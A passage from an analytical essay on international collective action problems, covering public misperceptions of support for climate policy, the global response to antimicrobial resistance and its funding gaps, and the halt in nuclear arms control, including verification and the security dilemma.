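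The researchers also asked people to guess how many of their fellow citizens would give the 1 percent. The average guess was 43 percent, 26 points too low, and people underestimated the figure in all 125 countries. Americans make a similar mistake about policy. Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022), in *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support by nearly half*, found that 66 to 80 percent of Americans supported major climate policies, while the public guessed that only 37 to 43 percent did.

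This misperception could matter a good deal, because Andre and colleagues found that people who expected more of others were themselves more willing to pay. If many people hold back only because they think others will, as in a coordination game, telling them the truth might be enough to change what they do. The survey can't establish this, because generous people may assume that others are like them. Whether free riding is what holds countries back is a separate dispute.

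A bigger doubt is whether people would pay. They can tell a pollster they support "fighting global warming" without paying anything, and each can imagine a policy they like. Voters have often turned against particular measures. In France, the yellow vest protests of 2018 led the government to drop a rise in fuel tax. Voters in Washington State, one of the greener US states, rejected a carbon tax in 2016 and a carbon fee in 2018. *Fighting Climate Change*, by Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, surveyed 40,000 people in 20 countries and found that support for a policy depended largely on whether people thought it would work, be fair to the poor, and leave their own household worse off.

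In June 2021, 51.6 percent of Swiss voters rejected a law that would have raised charges on fuel and air tickets. Two years later, 59 percent approved a law that committed the country to net-zero emissions by 2050, with subsidies for new heating systems and no new taxes.

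## Antimicrobial resistance: national plans, missing money and too few new drugs

Antibiotic resistance already kills more than a million people a year. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned of it in 1945, and governments have since agreed on plans and a target. But most have not fully funded their plans, and companies that develop new antibiotics often lose money even when the drugs work.

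### How bacteria become resistant

Antibiotics favour resistant bacteria by killing the others. Bacteria occasionally make mistakes when they copy their DNA, and a few of these mistakes protect the cell from a drug, for example by letting it pump the drug out or break it down. Suppose a patient carries a billion bacteria, of which a hundred happen to resist an antibiotic, and a course of treatment kills all but one in ten million of the rest. About a hundred ordinary bacteria survive alongside the hundred resistant ones, so the resistant share rises from one in ten million to about half. The immune system usually kills the survivors. If it fails, or if the patient has already infected somebody else, the next infection may be much harder to treat.

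Bacteria also pass on resistance genes, even between species. An antibiotic taken for one infection reaches the trillions of mostly harmless bacteria in the gut, where resistant strains can multiply and later pass their genes to dangerous bacteria. So a patient who takes an antibiotic for a cold, which is viral, gets no benefit and still adds to resistance. *When Does Overuse of Antibiotics Become a Tragedy of the Commons?* cites mathematical models, historical data and prospective studies that all link heavier use to more resistance.

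This is why economists treat the effectiveness of antibiotics as a common-pool resource. *Do We Need to Put Society First?* compares it to Garrett Hardin's shared pasture, where each herdsman gains by adding another cow although the herds together ruin the grass. The comparison is imperfect because a course of antibiotics can benefit other people as well as harm them, since curing a contagious disease protects them too. The pasture is also fixed, unlike the stock of antibiotics, which chemists can add to. People can use the old drugs more sparingly or develop new ones, but these remedies conflict because a company earns little from a drug that doctors avoid prescribing.

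### From Fleming to the O'Neill review

In his Nobel lecture in December 1945, Fleming warned that once anyone could buy penicillin in a shop, "the ignorant man may easily underdose himself" and make his microbes resistant. He worried about doses too small to kill the microbes, but full courses also favour resistant bacteria. At Hammersmith Hospital in London, the bacteriologist Mary Barber found that 14 percent of *Staphylococcus aureus* strains resisted penicillin in 1946 and 59 percent in 1948.

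For a few decades doctors could usually switch to another drug, because companies kept discovering new ones. They had found most of the main families of antibiotics by 1970. Discoveries then became rare, but governments did not adopt a global action plan through the World Health Organization (WHO) until 2015, seventy years after Fleming's lecture. They promised to write national plans within two years.

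The economist Jim O'Neill, who completed a review for the British government in 2016, warned that resistant infections could kill 10 million people a year by 2050 and cost the world $100 trillion in lost output by then. The 10 million figure became famous, but the data behind it were weak. De Kraker, Stewardson and Harbarth (2016), in *Will 10 Million People Die a Year due to Antimicrobial Resistance*, objected that nobody had reliable figures for how many resistant infections occurred or how many patients died because of the resistance. They also doubted that projecting such numbers decades ahead was useful.

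That September, world leaders met at the United Nations to discuss antimicrobial resistance. Their aim was to raise awareness, according to CIDRAP's *UN calls for action, accountability on antimicrobial resistance*, and they set no numerical target for reducing deaths. Governments had clearly acknowledged the danger by then, but there was still no goal to judge them by.

### Counting the deaths

The best estimates of deaths from resistance now come from Naghavi, Vollset and colleagues (2024), in *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021*. They counted these deaths in two ways. Deaths *attributable* to resistance are those that would not have happened if every resistant infection had instead been caused by bacteria that the drugs still kill. Deaths *associated* with resistance are those that would not have happened if people had never had the resistant infections.

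Suppose 40 patients in a hospital die of resistant infections, and 30 of them would have died even if the drugs had worked. Then 40 deaths are associated with resistance, but only 10 are attributable to it. The ratio is roughly the same worldwide.

| Deaths from bacterial resistance (millions a year) | 2021 | Forecast for 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Attributable | 1.14 (1.00–1.28) | 1.91 (1.56–2.26) |
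| Associated | 4.71 (4.23–5.19) | 8.22 (6.85–9.65) |

The ranges in brackets are 95 percent uncertainty intervals. The forecast total for 2025 to 2050 is about 39 million attributable deaths, with a range of 33 to 46 million. O'Neill's figure is far higher, though it also included malaria and HIV.

Nobody counts these deaths directly. The researchers first estimated how many people died with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They then estimated what share of those deaths came from each kind of infection and each bacterium, how often that bacterium was resistant, and how much the resistance raised the risk of dying. They drew on 520 million records but had to use statistical models for countries with no data. *Top 10 Public Health Challenges in 2025* reports that 48 percent of countries sent no data to WHO's surveillance system for 2023, and about half of those that did lacked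 the means to produce reliable figures. The data are probably good enough to show that resistance kills on the scale of a major disease, but they are much weaker for any one poor country.

Naghavi and colleagues described their main scenario, with 39 million deaths, as the most likely future. They expect annual attributable deaths to rise by about 70 percent between 2022 and 2050, so they are in effect predicting that governments will not do enough. Journalists often turn this prediction into a warning, in Schubert's terms, by presenting the deaths as what will happen if nobody acts, as in the headline of Shetty (2026), *Without Urgent Action, AMR Could Cause 39 Million Deaths By 2050*.

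The past trend is better than the total indicates, because deaths from resistance fell by more than half among children under five between 1990 and 2021. Fewer children caught dangerous infections, largely thanks to vaccines and cleaner water. Over the same period, deaths rose by over 80 percent among people aged 70 and older, and the ageing of the world's population accounts for much of the expected increase in deaths.

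### The 2024 target and the missing money

At a second UN meeting in September 2024, governments set a target of reducing deaths associated with bacterial resistance by 10 percent by 2030, from 4.95 million in 2019 to just under 4.5 million (UN General Assembly, *Political declaration of the high-level meeting on antimicrobial resistance*, 2024). The estimate of 4.71 million for 2021 is weak evidence of progress, even though it is almost halfway to the target. Infections other than Covid-19 became less common during the first two years of the pandemic, and the 2019 baseline comes from an earlier study, *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance in 2019* (2022), which covered a slightly different set of bacteria and drugs.

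Since the target covers deaths associated with resistance, governments could meet it by preventing infections, without making any bacterium less resistant. They stated in the same declaration that vaccination, clean water and better infection control could prevent more than 750,000 deaths from resistance a year in poorer countries. That is one and a half times the reduction the target requires, so the target is modest and governments already know how to meet it.

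The national plans lack money. The declaration included a goal of raising $100 million to help at least 60 percent of countries have funded plans by 2030. Spread over every country, that is about half a million dollars each. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados and a leading campaigner on resistance, called it "very, very modest". The South Centre, a think tank set up by developing countries, also judged the commitments on financing and overuse inadequate in *Leveraging the Antimicrobial Resistance Declarations of 2024* (2025).

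WHO surveys governments every year about their plans for tackling antimicrobial resistance. In November 2026 it reported that 173 countries had a plan, up from 79 in 2017 (*More countries have antimicrobial resistance plans but patients still lack testing*, 2026). But only 22 percent reported having both the necessary funding and full implementation, and only 36 percent had a national reference laboratory equipped to test for resistance in selected bacteria and fungi, against a target of 80 percent by 2030. Governments assess themselves in this survey, so the true position may be worse.

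It is hard to tell whether funding has improved. In 2024 only about one country in ten reported a dedicated budget for its plan, but this isn't directly comparable with the 22 percent, which came from a different question. In 2025 the British government decided to close the Fleming Fund, an aid programme that had helped poorer countries build laboratories and helped pay for the study by Naghavi and colleagues. Budget cuts have also weakened the UN bodies leading the work, according to *Governments Asked To Recommit To Fighting Antimicrobial Resistance At Ministerial Meeting* (Fletcher, 2026).

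Ministers met in Abuja, Nigeria, from 6 to 8 December 2026 to follow up on the declaration, and were due to adopt an agreement called the Abuja Compact at the end of the conference. In the October draft that Fletcher described, governments would recommit to the 2024 goals, cover more of the cost from their ordinary budgets and report more data. On the closing day, Adebowale-Tambe (2026), in *AMR*, summed up the compact's commitments as domestic financing and stronger accountability. WHO head Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus had asked for much the same, telling the conference that it must "move us from promises to implementation", quoted in allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026).

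Attendance was thin for a global meeting. The organisers' website, *5th Global Ministerial Conference on Antimicrobial Resistance*, listed registrations from 76 countries, but more than three quarters of the 1,861 people registered were Nigerian. allAfrica (2026) reported that Africa's public health agency told delegates that only a third of the continent's national plans had been costed, budgeted and given a way to monitor progress, and that most African countries were off track for 2030. But ReAct, a network that campaigns on resistance, credited earlier conferences with advancing numerical targets that governments later took up at the UN (*From dialogue to progress*, 2026).

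Rich countries miss their goals too. Britain has led much of the diplomacy on resistance, but its government reported on 4 December 2026 that its own national plan was not yet having the expected impact (Marshall, 2026, *Antimicrobial subscription model to start in 2027*).

### What a new antibiotic earns

Developing an antibiotic costs about $1.5 billion, and an average one brings in about $46 million a year, according to estimates that Benjamin Plackett reported in *Why big pharma has abandoned antibiotics* (2020). Ten years of sales at that rate come to $460 million, less than a third of the development cost, and the company still has to pay for manufacturing and marketing. Estimates of development cost vary widely with how many failed candidates the analyst includes and what return investors require, but the cost would have to be far lower for an average antibiotic to make a profit.

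Sales are low partly because doctors rightly reserve new antibiotics for patients whom older drugs cannot cure, which gives bacteria fewer chances to become resistant. A patient who needs one may take it for a week or two, whereas people take blood pressure pills for decades. Most infections still respond to old antibiotics that cost very little. *A Pandemic Instrument Can Start Turning Collective Problems into Collective Solutions* (Weldon, Liddell and colleagues, 2022) describes a mismatch between the market value of new antibiotics and their social value. A hospital benefits from having a reserve antibiotic available even in a year when no patient needs it, but the company is paid only when the drug is used.

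The Californian company Achaogen, for example, spent about 15 years developing plazomicin, an antibiotic for urinary tract infections that resist other drugs, with more than $100 million in support from the US government. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in June 2018. Sales for the rest of that year came to about $0.8 million, and in April 2019 Achaogen filed for bankruptcy. WHO added plazomicin to its list of essential medicines a few months later.

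Achaogen failed partly because of the market and partly because the FDA had declined, for lack of evidence, to approve plazomicin for bloodstream infections. That decision cut off the patients who needed the drug most. But other companies with approved antibiotics have also gone bankrupt, and most of the large drug companies have left the field.

### Paying for drugs that stay on the shelf

Governments can support new antibiotics with "push" funding, which pays for research before anyone knows whether a drug will work, or "pull" funding, which rewards a company that succeeds. CARB-X, a partnership based in Boston, provides push funding for early research. O'Neill recommended pull rewards of about a billion dollars for each valuable new antibiotic. Achaogen had plenty of push funding, which got its drug approved but did not keep the company in business afterwards.

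A subscription is a form of pull funding that separates a company's income from its sales. In 2022 the National Health Service in England began paying for two antibiotics this way, one from Pfizer and one from Shionogi. Each company receives up to £10 million a year, however many doses doctors prescribe, under a contract that can last ten years. The company then has no reason to promote heavy use, and doctors can hold the drug back without driving its maker out of business. Marshall reported that contracts under the wider scheme that follows this trial will start in 2027.

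Britain can't support a new antibiotic alone. Its £10 million a year for ten years comes to about $130 million, less than a tenth of what a drug costs to develop. Britain accounts for only about 7 percent of the economic output of the G7, the group of large rich democracies. If the other six members paid in proportion to their economies, the drug would earn about $1.8 billion over ten years. That is more than the estimated cost of development, though investors would discount payments that arrive so late. Each government is tempted to let the others pay, because any country can buy a drug once it is on the market.

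The United States is large enough to make a decisive difference by itself. Under the PASTEUR Act, first introduced in 2020, the government would pay between $750 million and $3 billion for access to a valuable new antibiotic, regardless of how much was sold. Its sponsors later cut the total budget from $11 billion to $6 billion, but the bill stalled. Critics objected that regulators approve many antibiotics for being no worse than existing ones, so taxpayers could spend billions on drugs that help few patients. A good scheme would have to pay according to how much a drug adds to existing treatments, which is difficult to judge before resistance to the older drugs has spread. US legislators have also proposed more push funding, which supports research and development. CIDRAP's *Lawmakers seek to boost new antibiotic development* described a bipartisan bill, the Stop Superbugs Act, that would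 authorize the National Institutes of Health to facilitate clinical trials.

### Too few antibiotics and too many

Many people die for lack of antibiotics, so it would be wrong to reduce their use everywhere. Governments acknowledged in the 2024 declaration that poor access to antibiotics and diagnostic tests kills more people than resistance does. *Social science contributions to the global action plan on antimicrobial resistance* cites an estimate of 5.7 million deaths a year from poor access. Poor access can also make resistance worse, because untreated infections spread and people who cannot afford full courses may share one with relatives or buy substandard drugs.

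Naghavi and colleagues compared two ways to reduce the deaths they forecast. A steady supply of new drugs against Gram-negative bacteria, which include some of the hardest to treat, would prevent about 11 million deaths from resistance between 2025 and 2050. Better care for severe infections and better access to antibiotics would prevent about 92 million deaths. That total exceeds the 39 million deaths forecast from resistance because it includes deaths that resistance did not cause. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since improving care everywhere would be a far larger undertaking than funding a few dozen laboratories. Still, it suggests that the shortage of new antibiotics gets too much of the attention.

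Governments have set a goal for antibiotic use in people that still allows countries to treat more patients. WHO sorts antibiotics into three groups: Access drugs, which are mostly older and less likely to promote resistance, Watch drugs, which need more care, and Reserve drugs for last resort. Access drugs should make up at least 70 percent of human use worldwide by 2030. A uniform tax on antibiotics would be harder to justify. *Antibiotic resistance as a tragedy of the commons* makes an ethical case for taxing antibiotic use in humans, and such a tax might discourage people from taking the drugs for colds. But where parents already struggle to pay for treatment, children could die as a result.

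The case for cutting use is stronger on farms, where animals often receive antibiotics to prevent disease in crowded conditions or speed growth. Livestock receive an estimated 73 percent of antimicrobials sold worldwide, according to *World Leaders Approve Milestone Commitment to Reduce Deaths from Antibiotic Resistance* (Fletcher, 2024). An earlier draft of the UN declaration set a target of cutting animal use by 30 percent by 2030. Negotiators dropped it under pressure from the farm industry and meat-producing countries, and governments promised only to "strive to meaningfully reduce" farm use. Haileyesus Getahun, who had led the UN agencies' joint secretariat on resistance, told Fletcher that the industry had influenced some governments and even divided the agencies. This was a distributive conflict, because the cost of a ban falls on particular producers, who can organize against it,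 while everybody shares the benefit.

The European Union overcame that opposition at home. It banned antibiotics as growth promoters in 2006 and their routine use on farms in 2022. In 25 European countries, sales of antibiotics for farm animals, adjusted for the number and size of the animals, fell by 53 percent between 2011 and 2022, according to the European Medicines Agency. Danish farmers had given up growth promoters by 2000 and later produced more pigs than before. Worldwide, antibiotic use in animals has fallen much more slowly. WHO's *Draft updated global action plan on antimicrobial resistance 2026–2036* (2026) reported a 5 percent fall between 2020 and 2022, and warned that farm use could be 29.5 percent higher in 2040 than in 2019.

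### One collective action problem or several?

Weldon and colleagues divided the work on resistance into conserving existing antibiotics, developing new ones, getting them to people who lack them and preventing infections. They warned that treating resistance as a common-pool problem explains only part of this work. That seems right, because countries have very different reasons for doing each part.

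Preventing infections mostly benefits the country that does it. In 2004 the British government told English hospitals to halve their MRSA bloodstream infections by 2008. MRSA is a form of *Staphylococcus aureus* that resists many antibiotics. The hospitals met the target, mainly through better hygiene, and annual cases fell from about 7,700 in 2003–04 to about 1,100 in 2011–12. Worldwide, deaths attributable to MRSA more than doubled over the three decades to 2021. England made progress without an international agreement, but it needed trained staff and working laboratories, which many poorer countries lack.

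Conserving antibiotics is closer to the shared pasture, but it conflicts less with a country's own interests than the theory implies. Weldon and colleagues argued that cutting overuse in one country may make little difference if others don't do the same. Resistant bacteria do travel with people and food, but much of the damage from overuse is local. In *Restricting the use of antibiotics in food-producing animals*, Tang and colleagues (2017) pooled studies of farms that had cut antibiotic use and found that the share of resistant bacteria in the animals typically fell by 10 to 15 percentage points, though the evidence that this protects the wider public was weaker.

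Free riding is the main obstacle to developing new drugs, and poorer countries' access to them depends mostly on whether rich countries will pay. Solving one of these problems can make another worse. Selling more of a new antibiotic helps a company fund the next one, but bacteria become resistant sooner. If doctors hold the drug back to slow resistance, its maker may go bankrupt. Subscriptions remove that conflict in the countries that pay for them, but they don't get the drug to other countries unless the contracts require it.

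Several researchers have proposed a treaty to deal with all of this together. *Exploring Models for an International Legal Agreement on the Global Antimicrobial Commons* argues for a binding agreement modelled on the climate treaties, although governments have still missed their goals under those. Weldon and colleagues wanted to include resistance in the pandemic treaty that governments were then negotiating. Rich countries would accept stricter limits on use and pay for most of the new drugs, while poorer ones would get better access. There would also be a regular forum, a scientific panel and some means of enforcement. Governments have since set up a separate scientific panel on resistance, but the pandemic agreement they adopted in May 2025 has no limits on antibiotic use and no fund for new antibiotics.

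## Nuclear disarmament: deep cuts, then a halt

Governments have gone further in controlling nuclear weapons than in limiting emissions or protecting antibiotics. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on binding limits and let each other's inspectors onto their missile bases to check compliance. The world now has about 83 percent fewer nuclear warheads than in 1986. But the cuts have almost stopped, and all nine nuclear-armed states are upgrading their weapons. The last treaty limiting the two largest arsenals expired in February 2026.

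### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946 the UN General Assembly passed its first resolution, which set up a commission to propose ways of eliminating atomic weapons. The United States was then the only country with atomic bombs, and had about nine by the middle of that year. In June its delegate, the financier Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would own or control every dangerous stage of atomic work, starting with the uranium mines. Countries that broke the rules would be punished, and no member of the Security Council could veto the punishment. Once the system was running, the United States would dispose of its bombs.

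Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would first ban the bomb and destroy any they had within three months, then work out controls. Each government was asking the other to take the first risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have to open its territory and stop its own bomb project while the United States kept its bombs for an unspecified time. Under Gromyko's, the United States would give up its bombs with no way to find out whether the Soviet Union was building some in secret, as it already was. The commission approved Baruch's plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

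Historians disagree about whether either government wanted an agreement. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb, and he was unlikely to abandon it. The United States tested two bombs in the Pacific in July 1946, during the talks, and some American officials thought Baruch's insistence on removing the veto would make the plan fail. So the episode is weak evidence that states fail to agree even when they want to, but it does show how hard it is to settle whether inspection or disarmament should come first.

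### The duty to negotiate

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 allowed only the five countries that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 to keep them: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. The other members promised never to acquire any. In return, they got access to civilian nuclear technology and a pledge by every member, in Article VI, "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race at an early date and on nuclear disarmament. The article sets no numerical targets and no deadline. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving.

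The nuclear powers have generally read Article VI as a duty to negotiate, but not to succeed. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised unanimously that states must also bring the negotiations to a conclusion. That opinion was not binding, but at the treaty's review conference in 2000 the five powers accepted an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals. The other members had already lost some leverage by agreeing in 1995 to extend the treaty indefinitely.

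### From 70,000 warheads to 12,187

The Federation of American Scientists, a research group that tracks arsenals, puts the peak at about 70,300 warheads in 1986, nearly all of them American or Soviet. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimated 12,187 for January 2026. That total includes retired warheads that have not yet been dismantled. PIR Center's *Additional Infographics for Chapter 2* reproduces SIPRI's figures for the two previous years, which make it possible to separate retired warheads from the rest.

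| January | Usable warheads | Retired warheads | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 9,585 | 2,820 | 12,405 |
| 2025 | 9,614 | 2,627 | 12,241 |
| 2026 | 9,745 | 2,442 | 12,187 |

The total number of warheads fell by 54 during 2025, as the number of retired warheads fell by 185 and the number of usable ones rose by 131. Between 1986 and 2010 the total had fallen by an average of about 2,000 a year. Russia and the United States are still dismantling weapons they retired long ago, but more slowly each year. Kristensen and Korda expect that new warheads may soon enter the stockpiles faster than old ones leave the inventory, which would raise the total.

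The growth in usable warheads is less certain than the table suggests. About two thirds of the increase in 2025 was in Russia, and part of that reflects new information about weapons Russia may already have had. The rest came from small additions in China, India and North Korea. Government plans are better evidence of where arsenals are heading. China has about 620 warheads and is still adding to them, Britain has raised the ceiling on its stockpile from 225 to 260, and France plans two more squadrons of nuclear-capable aircraft. North Korea's stated goal is to expand its arsenal "exponentially".

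### What the treaties limited and how inspectors checked

Three treaties between Washington and Moscow did most to limit the missiles and bombers that carry nuclear weapons.

| Treaty | In force | Main limits on each side |
|---|---|---|
| INF (Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces) | 1988–2019 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km |
| START I (Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty) | 1994–2009 | 6,000 warheads on 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers |
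| New START | 2011–2026 | 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers |

None of these treaties limited stored warheads or required anyone to destroy a warhead. Satellites can detect a missile silo or a submarine in port, but a warhead is small enough to fit in a van. The negotiators therefore limited what they could count, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites.

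Under the INF treaty, the two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles in three years while inspectors from the other side watched. American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk, near the Urals, for 13 years and checked what left it, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same in Utah. Under START I, the two countries counted warheads by assigning a fixed number to each type of missile. They also exchanged data from missile tests so that neither could secretly develop a missile that carried more.

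New START inspectors could count the warheads on a missile. They arrived at short notice and chose a missile, and the hosts removed its nose cone and covered the warheads. The inspectors could then compare the number of covered objects with the number the hosts had declared, without learning anything about the warheads' design. If a country had put extra warheads on 20 of its 200 missiles, inspectors who checked ten missiles at random would have about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one of the 20. Each side could carry out up to 18 inspections of all kinds a year, and the two sides carried out 328 in total.

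The history of the INF treaty suggests, but can't prove, that inspections matter. The treaty's inspections ended in 2001, as planned. The United States later accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile from 2008 onwards. Russia denied this, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

The two governments also made large cuts without a treaty. In September 1991 George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw nearly all its short-range nuclear weapons from ships and foreign bases, keeping bombs for aircraft in Europe. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. These pledges took effect much faster than a treaty could have, but nobody inspected the results and either government could reverse its cuts. Kristensen and Korda point out that the United States is now developing a nuclear cruise missile for its navy, in violation of a pledge it made in 1992.

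### No treaty and no talks

New START had stopped working properly long before it expired on 5 February 2026. Inspections ended in March 2020 because of Covid-19 and never resumed. Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023, though Russia said it would stay within the treaty's limits. He later offered to keep to them for a year after the treaty ended if the United States did the same. Donald Trump turned him down, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), and his secretary of state called for a "new era" of arms control that would include China.

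No agreement has replaced the treaty. Two days after it expired, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned reports of a handshake deal under which neither side would do anything drastic for six months while they talked. If there was such a deal, it ran out in August. That month, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026; roughly, "How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good") reported that Washington had declined to extend the limits. According to the Arms Control Association, Washington was still not negotiating with either Russia or China in December. The exchange of official data has also ended, so outsiders know less about the American and Russian arsenals.

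On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen, China. They declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no talks on cutting weapons, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin acknowledged that the declaration was unambitious and that nobody would be forced to comply. The Arms Control Association, which campaigns for disarmament, objected that the five NPT nuclear powers have held such a formal dialogue since 2010 without tangible results.

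China refuses three-way cuts because the United States has about six times as many usable warheads as it does, and Russia about seven times as many. If all three cut by the same proportion, China would stay far behind, while a common ceiling that the other two would accept might let it build more warheads. The United States is unwilling to limit itself to Russia's level while China is building, so the two governments can no longer settle the dispute without China.

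The NPT's members meet every few years to review the treaty, and in May 2026 they failed for the third conference in a row to agree on a final document. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reported that one important obstacle was a sentence declaring that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on it, while Iran rejected it and wanted the text to condemn American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime" but never put the draft to a decision.

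The members' talks had broken down in 2015 over a proposed weapons-free zone in the Middle East and in 2022 over Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant. Disarmament was not the immediate cause of the breakdown in any of these three years, and the treaty remains in force. An agreed text might not have changed much, since the nuclear powers carried out little of the disarmament section of the 64-point action plan that members adopted in 2010. Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, found members still divided over disarmament, the spread of weapons and civilian nuclear power.

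Countries without nuclear weapons have meanwhile written their own treaty, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 2021, bans its members from making, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. According to nuclear-news' *Exciting conclusion to the Nuclear Ban Treaty review* (2026), 101 countries have signed or joined it, just over half the world's total.

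Unlike the NPT conference, the ban treaty's first review conference ended in consensus, on 4 December 2026. Members adopted a declaration and nine decisions, including a mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it (Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026)). In the declaration they challenged "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence" (Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026)). Agreement was easier because none of the countries present had any warheads to give up.

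### The security dilemma

A government can want fewer nuclear weapons and still have a reason to build more. The political scientist John Herz called this kind of trap the "security dilemma" in 1950, and Robert Jervis analysed it in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978). It arises when the things a state does to protect itself make other states less safe. With nuclear weapons it works roughly like this:

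1. A state wants to be sure that it could still retaliate after a surprise attack, which strategists call a second-strike capability.
2. It cannot see everything its rival is building or know what the rival intends, so it prepares for what the rival might be able to do.
3. It adds missiles, hides them in submarines or builds defences against incoming ones.
4. The rival cannot tell whether these are for retaliating or for striking first. Either way its own ability to retaliate looks weaker, so it builds more as well.
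5. The first state treats the rival's response as confirmation of its fears.

Kristensen and Korda think the wish for a secure second strike is perhaps the most important reason for the current upgrades. China's new missile silos seem to serve that purpose, but American officials have to consider what else China could do with them. Missiles that carry several warheads make the problem worse, because one of them can destroy the missiles in up to ten silos. A government that fears such an attack is under pressure to launch its own missiles before it loses them.

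To put numbers on the effect of distrust, suppose that two rivals each rank the outcomes as in this table, where a higher number is better for the state making the choice.

| | Rival cuts | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| State cuts | 4 | 0 |
| State builds | 3 | 2 |

Each state likes mutual cuts best, so this is a coordination game, not a prisoner's dilemma. Let *p* be a state's estimate of the probability that its rival will cut. On average, cutting is worth 4*p* and building is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, so cutting is better only when *p* is above two thirds. A state that is 60 percent sure that its rival will cut will therefore build, even though it would prefer mutual cuts and thinks its rival probably would too.

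Suppose that inspectors would detect cheating early enough for the state to catch up, which raises the value of being cheated from 0 to 1.5. Cutting is then worth 4*p* + 1.5(1 − *p*), which is better than building whenever *p* is above one third. The state can now find cutting worth the risk without trusting its rival any more than before. This is why treaties with inspections, which some writers propose as a model for agreements on AI, can work between enemies.

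Verification also has to become stricter as arsenals shrink. Fifty hidden warheads would hardly matter to a country with 3,700, but they would give a cheat enormous power over a country with none. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *A World without Nuclear Weapons?* (2009) that abolition might be less stable than people hope, because several countries would keep plans to rebuild their arsenals quickly and each would fear that another might finish first.

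But the security dilemma doesn't explain every new weapon. Kristensen and Korda also blame ageing equipment, media hype and corporate lobbying. The new American land-based missile, the Sentinel, is running about 81 percent over its original budget, and officials approved it after dismissing alternatives that appeared viable and cheaper. That looks more like a distributive conflict in which the contractors won. Some governments also want nuclear weapons for more than safety. Russia has used nuclear threats to discourage other countries from helping Ukraine, and better inspections would not remove that motive.

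### Do the nuclear powers want to disarm?

The main objection to treating nuclear weapons as a collective failure is that nuclear-armed governments may not regard their arsenals as the danger. When the ban treaty was adopted in 2017, the United States, Britain and France said that they did not intend ever to join it and that nuclear deterrence had been "essential to keeping the peace" for over 70 years. Kenneth Waltz, a leading theorist of international relations, argued in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981) that these weapons make leaders cautious because even a small chance of retaliation outweighs anything they could win. A government that agrees keeps its weapons because it thinks giving them up would make war more likely. It disagrees with abolitionists about the stakes, whereas a government that misses its climate target has usually accepted that climate change is harmful.

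The five NPT powers have, however, repeatedly signed up to the goal of abolition. They did so in Article VI and in the undertaking of 2000, and in January 2022, according to the Arms Control Association, they declared that they sought "the ultimate goal of a world without nuclear weapons with undiminished security for all". But the last five words allow any government that believes deterrence protects it to reply that disarming would diminish its security, and that the time has not come. The objection therefore seems largely right about abolition itself. Many officials in these governments probably don't want to reach the goal their governments have declared, so the failure to reach it is weak evidence about whether people act on dangers they agree about.

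The objection is much weaker against the nearer obligations in Article VI, to negotiate and to end the arms race. A government can believe in deterrence and still think that a few hundred warheads are enough. Britain and France have relied on fewer than 300 each, and China did so for decades. Washington and Moscow could have kept their last limits without giving up deterrence, and Putin and Trump have both said that they want an agreement. Putin's offer did not bring back inspections, so it would have been hard to check, but it was at least a basis for talks. This failure is closer to the climate case, because governments missed a goal that they still endorsed.

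Nuclear-armed governments also agree that nobody should start a nuclear war by mistake, but they have come close to doing so. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges near a Soviet submarine, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Crew members later said that the captain wanted to use it and that another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, helped calm him. In November 1979 a training program made American warning screens show a massive Soviet attack. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a real attack would not begin with only five, and reported a false alarm. *Too Close for Comfort*, a 2014 study by Patricia Lewis and colleagues for the think tank Chatham House, found 13 cases between 1962 and 2002 in which somebody nearly used nuclear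 weapons.

Defenders of deterrence can answer that no weapon was launched in any of these cases, so the safeguards and the people worked. That is fair where several independent checks stood between the error and a launch, but less reassuring where the outcome depended on who happened to be on duty. Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads are still on high alert, ready for use within minutes, and most of them belong to Russia and the United States. Both countries have long insisted that they need this readiness to avoid losing their missiles to a first strike. Each would be safer from accidents if both lowered their alert levels, but neither wants to go first.

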